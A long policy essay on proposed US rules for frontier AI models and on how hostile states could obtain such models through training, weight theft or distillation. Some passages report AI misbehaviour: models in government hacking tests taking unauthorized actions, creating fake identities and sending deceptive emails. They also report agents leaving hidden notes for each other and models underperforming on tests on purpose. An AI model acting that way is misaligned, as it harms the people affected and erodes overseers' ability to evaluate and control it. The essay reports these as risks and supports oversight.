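Bessent's public position has also changed. By early October he was calling on the industry to police itself and describing warnings of existential risk as alarmist, according to Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads a White House task force that has 120 days to say what responsibility the federal government should have for AI, so its report is due early in 2027.

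By then Democrats will control Congress. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that several bills and drafts in circulation, some of them bipartisan, proposed safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and compulsory incident reports. Lawmakers had no clear consensus on which of these could pass or whether federal rules should override state laws. A bill creating a new regulator with binding powers would also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

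## How a regulator would control the building of a model

No federal law in the United States requires a developer to ask permission before it trains a frontier model. Several proposals would add controls between the first plans and the finished model. We can see how they would work by following an imaginary developer called Halden. Over the past three years it has taken in $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI, and it now plans to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

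The most detailed text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run the system. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), introduced by Senator Josh Hawley in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test models. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as summarized by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, would create a cabinet department and pause advanced development until the department had rules in place. Amodei published five principles for legislation in November. He wants risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the whole industry.

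### Which companies the law covers

Under the FRONTIER Act, a frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. (The introduced text has "10✖26", presumably meant as 10²⁶.) The count includes fine-tuning and other later training, so Halden can't get under the threshold by moving work from pre-training to post-training.

A model could also stay under the threshold in other ways. The definition doesn't mention the computing that went into a teacher model, so another company could distill a smaller model from the answers of Halden's model and stay below the line. Better methods also make the threshold less useful every year. If they halved the computing needed for a given level of ability each year (an invented rate), a model as capable as Halden's would take 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations next year and 0.75 × 10²⁶ the year after, when it would no longer count as a frontier model. The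 Under Secretary could raise the threshold but never lower it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, starts from the same 10²⁶ operations but would have the regulator adjust the figure on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a test of capability.

The heavier duties in the FRONTIER Act also depend on a developer's revenue and spending. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one, such as Halden, has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Halden can't avoid the duties by splitting itself up, because the bill adds together the figures of affiliated companies. A developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test, so a startup that raised $15 billion, spent it all on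 training and sold nothing would never become "large" and would not have to register or publish a safety framework. Anthropic's June proposal avoids this gap by covering companies that meet either test.

S. 2938 applies to anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies an advanced system, regardless of revenue. That could include a small firm that retrains somebody else's open-weight model. The bill applies from the first steps toward a training run.

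Sanders and Casar define superintelligence, which they would ban, as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second part would stop a developer from escaping the ban by hiding an ability behind filters. But somebody has to measure the ability, and a company can train its model to do badly on the tests. The definition is also very broad. Amodei writes that AI is already surpassing people "in domain after domain", so a court might decide that the ban covers systems already on sale.

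### Registration

Once Halden qualifies as a large developer, it has at least 90 days to file a disclosure statement with the Under Secretary. The statement lists its offices, its contacts and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. Halden may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has a current statement and has paid a fee.

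Halden only has to file the form and can then carry on. The Under Secretary does not approve or reject it, as a licensing authority would. The list of owners might usefully reveal that a foreign government holds a stake, but the form has no questions about what Halden is training or where its chips are. A company that wanted to hide a project would not file, and the fine for that is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. The EU AI Act has a more useful rule, which requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the European threshold.

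### Risk assessment before training

Amodei wants a company to assess the risks each time it begins training a new frontier model or starts using one internally (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Before training, nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. Halden can forecast from its earlier models, but an assessor would mostly check its preparations, such as the security around the weights and the points at which staff will pause training to test the model.

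The FRONTIER Act has no such checkpoint for each training run. Instead, Halden would have to publish a framework that explains how it will recognize a dangerous ability, protect its weights, and decide whether to release a model or use it internally. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. Every three months, Halden would also send a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models.

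Frameworks began as voluntary documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who note that legislators increasingly build on them, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria to find out what each company had committed to do. ARI complains that the state laws require a framework without ensuring that it is any good.

A company can also write one document for the regulator and follow a different one internally. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to satisfy California's law alongside the policy it already had. He supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anybody can write requirements for them that a determined company couldn't game.

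The FRONTIER Act's definition of "acceptable" risk reduction is a more basic problem. Safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Halden expects its model to produce $500 billion in benefits, and the model has a 1% chance of causing $40 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $400 billion, so the model passes. Most people would want a regulator to worry about a 1% chance of losing more than a year of American output. Halden also has a strong incentive to overestimate the benefits.

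### Outside testing

Under the bill, an outside auditor checks once a year whether Halden has followed its own framework. Because Halden is very large, it must also hire a licensed private verifier to assess whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The verifier can demand unredacted records and interviews with staff, and its review also covers models that Halden uses only internally.

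The verifier sends a report to Halden and the Under Secretary at least every six months. Halden then has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about each recommendation, and the verifier has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate. The Under Secretary receives the result within 30 days of the original report and can order an extra assessment at any time. But the bill requires Halden only to describe its response. Regulations that the Under Secretary has yet to write will determine whether it must also fix the problem.

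Halden picks and pays the verifier, as bond issuers did with the credit-rating agencies. As the main safeguard, the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned about the problem. The verifier is otherwise almost immune from lawsuits. The timetable is another weakness, because companies' one year to comply starts only when the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier with room for a client. If no verifier qualifies, the duty never begins. ARI thinks no healthy market for this work exists yet and would have federal examiners do all of it at first. If a market develops, each company would eventually have two verifiers, one it chooses and one the government assigns.

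S. 2938 relies on government testers from the start. Halden would have to give the Department of Energy its code, training data and weights on request. Specialists would then attack the model much as sophisticated criminals might and give Halden a formal report. A developer may not release its model without taking part, but nothing in the bill stops it from releasing one that does terribly on the tests. The program's findings would go into a plan, due within 360 days, for permanent oversight that could include licensing.

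Government testers can also have accidents. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two models had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its hacking tests in July, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The models made fake identities on GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safety filters.

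### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei wants every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls. They would follow decisions as staff made them and could warn a regulator while there was still time to act. A report every six months would miss a mistake that staff made and corrected within days.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made voluntary commitments of this kind, and Amodei says evaluators have started work at Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks the companies are doing something good but aren't giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Such limits will be hard to avoid, because an evaluator who can see everything can also carry a valuable idea to a competitor. Halden's lawyers will therefore want exceptions, and the regulator has to judge which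 ones are really about trade secrets. Evaluators also can't stop a company themselves, so if Halden ignores a warning, somebody with legal authority has to step in.

### Permission

A license and a stop order can both keep a dangerous model off the market. Under a licensing law, Halden has the burden of proof and must satisfy the regulator before it goes ahead, whereas with a stop order it may go ahead unless the government shows that there is a danger.

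This matters most when the tests are inconclusive. Suppose evaluators estimate a 5% chance that Halden's model could help somebody make a biological weapon, and nobody knows how to make that estimate more precise. A licensing body could refuse to approve the model until somebody finds a way. Under the FRONTIER Act, which has no licensing step for models, Halden could probably release it, because the government would struggle to argue that the danger is imminent.

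Sanders and Casar take the strictest position, which is to pause advanced development until the new department has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Amodei's November principles would extend the blocking power from his June proposal to cover training and internal use.

Anthropic had circulated a weaker proposal in October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), drawing on a Politico report, describes a draft bill under which private evaluators would report serious dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge to stop the release. The danger had to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades control, and it had to threaten $1 billion in damage or about 50 deaths or serious injuries. A company spokesperson said the draft reflected the framework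 Anthropic had promoted since June. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who liked much of Amodei's November essay but said that this was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and that the bill did not try to do what the essay describes.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, oppose approving models one by one. Common Dreams reports their argument that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies could continue dangerous work with official approval. This is a strong argument against a regulator that approves any model it can't prove dangerous, but a weaker one against a regulator that can refuse approval when it doesn't know. However, a regulator that often refuses for this reason will delay Halden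 for months while a developer abroad keeps working.

### A speed limit

Amodei's fourth principle deals with AI that speeds up AI research. He suggests a waiting period before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Common Dreams puts the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days.

Suppose Halden needs 120 days to build each generation of model and can't start without help from the previous one, so it produces about three generations a year. A 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to 210 days and reduce output to fewer than two generations a year. If AI later shortens the building to 30 days, Halden could produce about 12 generations a year without the wait and three with it. The wait therefore has a much larger effect once AI does most of the research, which is when Amodei most wants a limit. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI still thinks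 the proposed waits are too short and would let progress accelerate dramatically from its present rate.

To enforce the wait, a regulator would need records of what Halden's researchers do with unreleased models. It would also have to decide what counts as "significantly greater capabilities". Halden could divide a large improvement into several small ones, none of which would trigger the wait. It could also use the old model to begin work on the next one, so the real delay would usually be shorter than in this example.

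Amodei's fifth principle would moderate how fast the whole industry's capabilities advance. An agency could check that pace only if companies agreed on how to measure capability.

### Supervision and incident reports

The FRONTIER Act requires Halden to publish a report on its model, including the results of its risk assessments, no later than the day it releases the model. Halden may have to publish another report if it later releases the weights or adds an important feature. It can redact trade secrets from the public version, but the Under Secretary gets the full version.

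Halden has 72 hours to tell the Under Secretary about loss of control, theft of the weights, catastrophic harm and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Halden must tell the police within 24 hours. California allows 15 days for most incidents, as does Anthropic's June framework, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A theft report is particularly valuable to a government worried about outsiders, because it may be the first sign that one of them has a copy of a frontier model.

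But the 72 hours begin only when Halden has good reason to think an incident has happened. Nolan recounts that OpenAI researchers later traced the July break-in at Hugging Face to early May, when agents that couldn't complete their security tasks began leaving notes for each other in an internal software repository. A reporting deadline doesn't help until someone notices a problem, so a regulator also has to check that companies are looking for them.

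### The stop order

If the verifier finds that Halden's model can plan attacks on power grids and that its safeguards don't work, the FRONTIER Act requires the verifier to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

Halden normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem before the Secretary issues a provisional order, unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect as soon as Halden receives it. Halden can ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with new findings. A court can review the final order, but until then Halden can bring only constitutional claims.

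| Proposal | Who acts first | When a judge gets involved |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | After a final order, if the company sues |
| ARI's blueprint | Senior officials | Within 72 hours, or the order lapses |
| Anthropic's October draft | A private evaluator reports the danger | Before any order takes effect |

A hearing before a judge protects Halden from a president with a grudge, but an attack on a power grid could be over before the hearing takes place. ARI's version seems a reasonable compromise, because it lets the government act at once and gives it three days to find its evidence.

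The bill also extends an order to models that others later train on the suspended model's outputs, which in principle includes distilled copies. But the order binds only Halden, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly work with them. A foreign lab that had already collected a million of the model's answers could go on using them. If Halden had published the weights, the order would stop Halden but not the people who had downloaded them.

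### The June 2026 restriction

The export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026 were not based on a licensing statute. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

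The government and Anthropic disagree about the danger. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), officials had heard through Amazon's chief executive that an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Lutnick gave no specific reasons in his letter, so an outsider has little basis for judging who was right.

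Lutnick relied on export law. A 2018 statute allows controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and existing regulations let the department demand a license where a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers at Mayer Brown write in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* that the department had apparently never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In earlier opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

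On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to some security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned on July 1.

The government can already stop a release within hours. But Lutnick's letter dealt with foreigners' access, so Anthropic's American staff could have kept training the models. The FRONTIER Act would bar the president and every agency from restricting a model over an imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's procedure. That would rule out another such letter on those grounds, though a provisional order could still keep a model off the market for longer than the June controls, which lasted 18 days. The Secretary would have to state a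 reason, hold a hearing if the company asked for one, and meet a deadline.

### What a fine is worth

S. 2938 sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day for a developer that refuses to take part in testing or releases a model without taking part. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. That is about $185 million a day, so the minimum fine is roughly 0.5% of the company's daily revenue.

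A company in that position could treat the fine as a fee. If a new model brought in a tenth of its revenue, or $18.5 million a day, the company would have $17.5 million left after the fine, before its other costs. A ban on release would cost it the whole $18.5 million. The ban therefore gives a company a much stronger reason to cooperate than the minimum fine does, and that reason grows with the model's revenue.

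But the penalty in S. 2938 for breaking the release ban is the same fine, so a company could in theory pay $1 million a day and keep selling. A judge could set a higher fine, because the bill has no maximum, and large customers might refuse to buy an illegal product. The FRONTIER Act is clearer about enforcing its emergency orders. The Attorney General can get a court order against a company that violates one, without the usual proof that other remedies would fail. The maximum fine is $10 million a day, about 5% of Anthropic's daily revenue, compared with $1 million a day for most other violations. Anyone who willfully violates an emergency order faces up to 10 years in prison.

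Sanders and Casar go much further, with penalties too severe for executives to treat as a business expense. People who break the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

A release ban is less effective against a company that makes money by using a model internally, for instance to trade shares or design its next model. The regulator would need to know about that use and be able to stop it.

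### The rules already in force

The EU AI Act comes closest to the American proposals. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the FRONTIER Act. The Commission can add models trained with less compute because of their abilities or reach. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The largest fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, 3% would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

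The American state laws mostly require disclosure. California's covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York will give companies 72 hours to report an incident. The federal FRONTIER Act would replace the states' requirements on disclosure, audits and incident reports. That would save Halden from answering to several governments, but it would also remove the state rules as a fallback if a president left the federal office without staff. State attorneys general could still sue to enforce parts of the federal law. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that the states can exceed.

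China has something close to a license for chatbots and similar services. Under rules from 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, in practice before it opens the service to the public. The rules mostly concern content and exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public. A Chinese lab could therefore train a dangerous model for internal use without going through this process.

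| Instrument | What the developer must do | Can the government stop a model? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Register, publish a framework, accept audits, report incidents | Yes, in an emergency | Bill, not passed |
| S. 2938 | Give code, data and weights to federal testers on request | It bans release if the developer won't take part | Bill, not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause advanced work until rules exist, and never build superintelligence | Yes | Bill, not passed |
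| Amodei's principles | Assess risks, accept tests and embedded evaluators, respect speed limits | Yes | Proposal |
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission, evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents | Yes | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California law | Publish a framework and model reports, report incidents | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York law | Publish a framework, report incidents | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
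| Illinois law | Publish a framework, hire an independent auditor every year | No | Enacted, with audits from 2028 |
| China's generative AI rules | Assess and register public services | Yes | In force since August 2023 |
| US voluntary review | Offer a model for up to 30 days before release | Not formally | Companies agreed in August 2026 |
| White House accord | Monitor models and hire auditors | No | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 |
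| Export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Get a license before giving foreigners access | Yes | Revoked on June 30, 2026 |

The voluntary American review came from an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2. Nolan reports that leading companies accepted it at a White House meeting in August, but the administration does not plan to publish the rules. The order allows officials to keep secret the tests used to decide which models need review, and it leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency. During a review, the company's staff may have only limited access to the model, which would at least restrict internal use for a few weeks.

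Critics question how voluntary this is. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it a "de facto licensing regime", and ARI claims that the administration regularly prevents releases using criteria it hasn't specified.

According to Nolan's sources, the review apparently leaves out open-weight models. That would exclude the releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most. A hostile government can already download these models without having to steal them.

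## How a hostile state could obtain a dangerous model

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to the research group Epoch AI. A government that wants a newer model can train its own, steal another developer's weights, or distill another developer's model. China has the resources to attempt all three. Russia, Iran and North Korea have far less computing power, and most public information about them concerns their use of models built elsewhere.

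### Training a model from scratch

Koonin writes that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" for a determined actor, who doesn't need a classified industrial complex. He reasons that the methods are published and the computing power is for sale. Whether he is right depends on how capable a model the actor wants.

Halden, the imaginary developer in the previous section, planned a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100, the run takes about 208 million chip-hours. That would keep 100,000 chips busy for 87 days and, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, cost $417 million. A cloud company is very unlikely to rent out that many chips for three months without asking who the customer is.

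*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that this year's frontier training programs cost hundreds of millions of dollars and reports projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Research staff account for a quarter to half of development costs. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion to build and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, and its power and cooling take years to install.

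Koonin's example, a 70-billion-parameter model, is much smaller. Meta reported that training its Llama 3 model of that size, released in April 2024, took 6.4 million chip-hours, which would cost $12.8 million at the same rent. That is still a lot to charge to a credit card. But the research that Woodward and Rogoyski cite finds that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Four such periods have passed since Llama 3's release, so matching it today should cost about $800,000, which almost any government could afford. Koonin is therefore roughly right about models that were good in 2024, but his claim is off by a factor of several hundred for frontier models.

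Only the United States and China can currently build frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the two countries hold roughly nine tenths of the computing power behind frontier AI and that their developers built all fifty of the highest-ranked models. In their view, no other state is credibly on course to build frontier models independently. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, enough for hundreds of training runs, but it still depends on American chips and has accepted American conditions to get them.

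Staff numbers seem to matter less than experience. According to Qian, DeepSeek had only about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025. A state starting from nothing would have trouble finding even that many people who had trained a large model.

A regulator has little direct influence over a hostile state that trains its own model. It can't require a license for a training run in another country, so it has to work through the supply of chips or through diplomacy.

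### How long a small state would have to wait

Suppose a frontier model that costs $500 million to train today can plan an effective attack on a power grid. A small state with $10 million to spend on training has to wait until a model with the same ability costs a fiftieth as much to train.

If the computing needed halves every eight months and the price of computing stays the same, the cost falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year.

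| Years from now | Cost of the same ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | $500 million |
| 1 | $177 million |
| 2 | $63 million |
| 3 | $22 million |
| 4 | $8 million |

The cost falls to $10 million after 8 × log₂(50) months, or about 45 months. With $50 million to spend, the state would wait 27 months, about a year and a half less.

The rate is uncertain. Chips also get better, so the real cost should fall somewhat faster than in the table. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, suggests a much higher rate, with the computing needed to catch up with an existing model falling 60-fold a year. At that rate, our small state would wait less than 12 months. But a commenter replied that a few unusually inefficient models, such as Grok 3, drive the result, and that without them it would be close to earlier estimates. The wait could also be longer than the table shows,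 because the table assumes that the state can get chips and learn the better methods, some of which companies keep secret.

If the cost of training the best models keeps growing 3.5 times a year, next year's best model will cost $1.75 billion to train, and the small state will wait about five years for its equivalent. The state will fall further behind the leaders every year, but it will still get a model that can attack a power grid in under four years. For a regulator worried about power grids, that four-year wait matters more than the growing gap, because a grid whose weaknesses nobody has fixed by then will be just as vulnerable to an old model as to a new one.

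Even if a hostile state never stole or copied anything, rules on frontier developers would at best give everyone else a few years to prepare. Downloads, theft and distillation can shorten that time to months.

### How far behind China is

China could obtain a dangerous model before frontier training becomes cheap. People who argue about AI policy usually say China is some number of months behind the United States, and the number depends on how they measure the gap.

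The most common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Researchers can take the best Chinese model's score and look up when an American model first reached it. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven, and Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier in that time was American. The best score has been rising about 14 points a year, so researchers can also estimate that a model seven points behind is about six months behind.

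Neither method is exact, because scores rise in jumps as new models come out. A Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models, and the lag is longer when measured from the earlier, weaker one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines to both countries' scores and compare those. The choice of method can change the estimate a good deal. The four-month lag of open-weight models corresponded to an average gap of eight points, which is seven months of progress at the usual pace. Presumably the frontier had just risen unusually fast.

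Most recent estimates put Chinese models six to nine months behind American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says six and a half. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven, but suggests adding about two more because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models internal for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. The American testing office CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and thought the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index shows a fairly steady gap. Export controls and a crackdown on distillation may now widen the lag to as much as nine months, according to Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

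Stanford's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. But a small percentage lead can represent months of progress. On Epoch's index, the frontier takes six months to gain seven points, which is less than 5% of a score of 150.

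The lag also varies by ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models at mathematics but was further behind at cybersecurity. In July, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 41 tests of exploiting software flaws, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. It got through an entire simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, and the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have found the gap smaller. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* sums up the assessment as a lag of about six months in cyber abilities.

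China is behind mainly because its labs have much less computing power, perhaps a sixteenth of what the top American labs have. Its advantages in other areas help less than people often suppose. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian notes that electricity doesn't replace missing chips. She also cites research showing that, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

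The case for treating China as a dangerous outsider rests partly on what it does with its models. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) says the Chinese military is already buying commercial models, including DeepSeek models used to coordinate drone swarms. It also says only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of last year. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these labs and wants tighter export controls, so it has a reason to choose unflattering figures, though the CAISI result comes from the US government.

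China has AI rules, says it wants to keep AI under human control, and agreed in September to a hotline for AI incidents. A US regulator worried about a lab in Shanghai has to rely on the Chinese government's decision, but it at least has a government to talk to.

### Stealing the weights

A state that steals a model avoids the cost of training it. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, its weights would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. About 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips have enough memory to hold them, while training a frontier model takes something like 100,000 chips. Running thousands of copies at once would take many more than 20, so a state's computing power limits what it can do with a stolen model even when it doesn't prevent the theft.

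To steal a model, a state mainly needs a skilled intelligence service or a cooperative employee. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organization RAND, describes five levels of security. Only the highest is meant to withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, and RAND thought companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. China and Russia are the obvious candidates for such an operation. North Korea may be another, since the FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

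There is little public evidence that any state has taken a frontier model's weights. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, says it is "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is doing so now, but he offers no evidence. In the best-known related case, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets to benefit China. The files he stole described the chips and software in Google's AI data centers. The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak reassurance, since a company may not notice that somebody has copied a file, and a government that finds out may keep it secret.

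A domestic regulator can do more about theft than about foreign training, because the weights are on its own territory. It can set security standards, hire experts to try to break in, and forbid a company to train a stronger model until it has fixed the weaknesses they find. Wiblin suggests that Congress could pass the last of these even under the current president, since neither party wants China to take American models. The EU AI Act's security duty and the FRONTIER Act's requirement to report theft within 72 hours are milder measures against theft.

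Export law is a poor substitute for protecting model weights against theft. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations under export control, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. The rule would have stopped companies from sending these weights abroad without permission, but it would not have stopped spies from stealing them.

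Good security slows researchers down because they can't move files freely, and the delay falls on the companies that obey the law. But a law requiring Anthropic or OpenAI to protect their models would also hinder foreign intelligence services trying to steal them, so the objection that "the law misses the most dangerous actors" is misleading here. A rule that delays the development of a dangerous model also delays its theft.

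### Distillation

To distill a model, a developer needs access to the teacher, a model of its own to improve, and enough chips to train it. It doesn't need the teacher's weights. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that distillation therefore bypasses all the security companies have paid for to protect those weights. The American company's chips also produce the answers, which leaves the Chinese developer's own chips free for other uses. Other developers can then distill from the improved model.

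There is much more evidence of distillation than of theft. On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly warned that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (word fragments) from American models since 2024. The Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

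Two days later Anthropic published its own figures. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, who used over 3,500 fraudulent accounts. It attributed another 12 million, over 14 days in July, to DeepSeek. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) also gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Fable model. If each Alibaba exchange had produced 1,000 tokens at that price, the campaign would have cost about $7.6 million, a small fraction of the cost of a frontier training run.

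TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington has denied earlier accusations and said that Beijing takes intellectual property seriously. Distillation is a standard technique that developers everywhere use on their own models, but these companies are accused of using it on other companies' models, secretly and against the terms of service. Chinese researchers discuss the technique openly, and *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) surveys Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe how it works.

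How much China gains from distillation is harder to establish. The best estimate that ChinaTalk found comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. American labs have a 16-fold advantage in computing, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months, which would leave roughly the lag that Epoch observes. The estimate depends on scarce evidence, including experiments that DeepSeek ran with its R1 model. ChinaTalk argues that followers gain even more in total, because they can also buy older training data cheaply and copy efficiency improvements that American labs have already tested.

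The White House said in an April memo that models made by unauthorized distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original." Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer always true, and cites the hacking abilities of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the memo also warned that distillation can remove guardrails. Whoever distills a model chooses which of its outputs to train the new one on, and a hostile government has no reason to include the refusals.

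If IFP is even roughly right, Chinese labs are less independent than the objection assumes, because they depend on a steady supply of new American models to learn from. When American companies hold a model back for longer tests, Chinese labs also have to wait for it, so the United States loses less of its lead than the length of the delay suggests. ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with staying ahead than many people think. But a delay wouldn't slow Chinese labs on an ability they could develop without American models.

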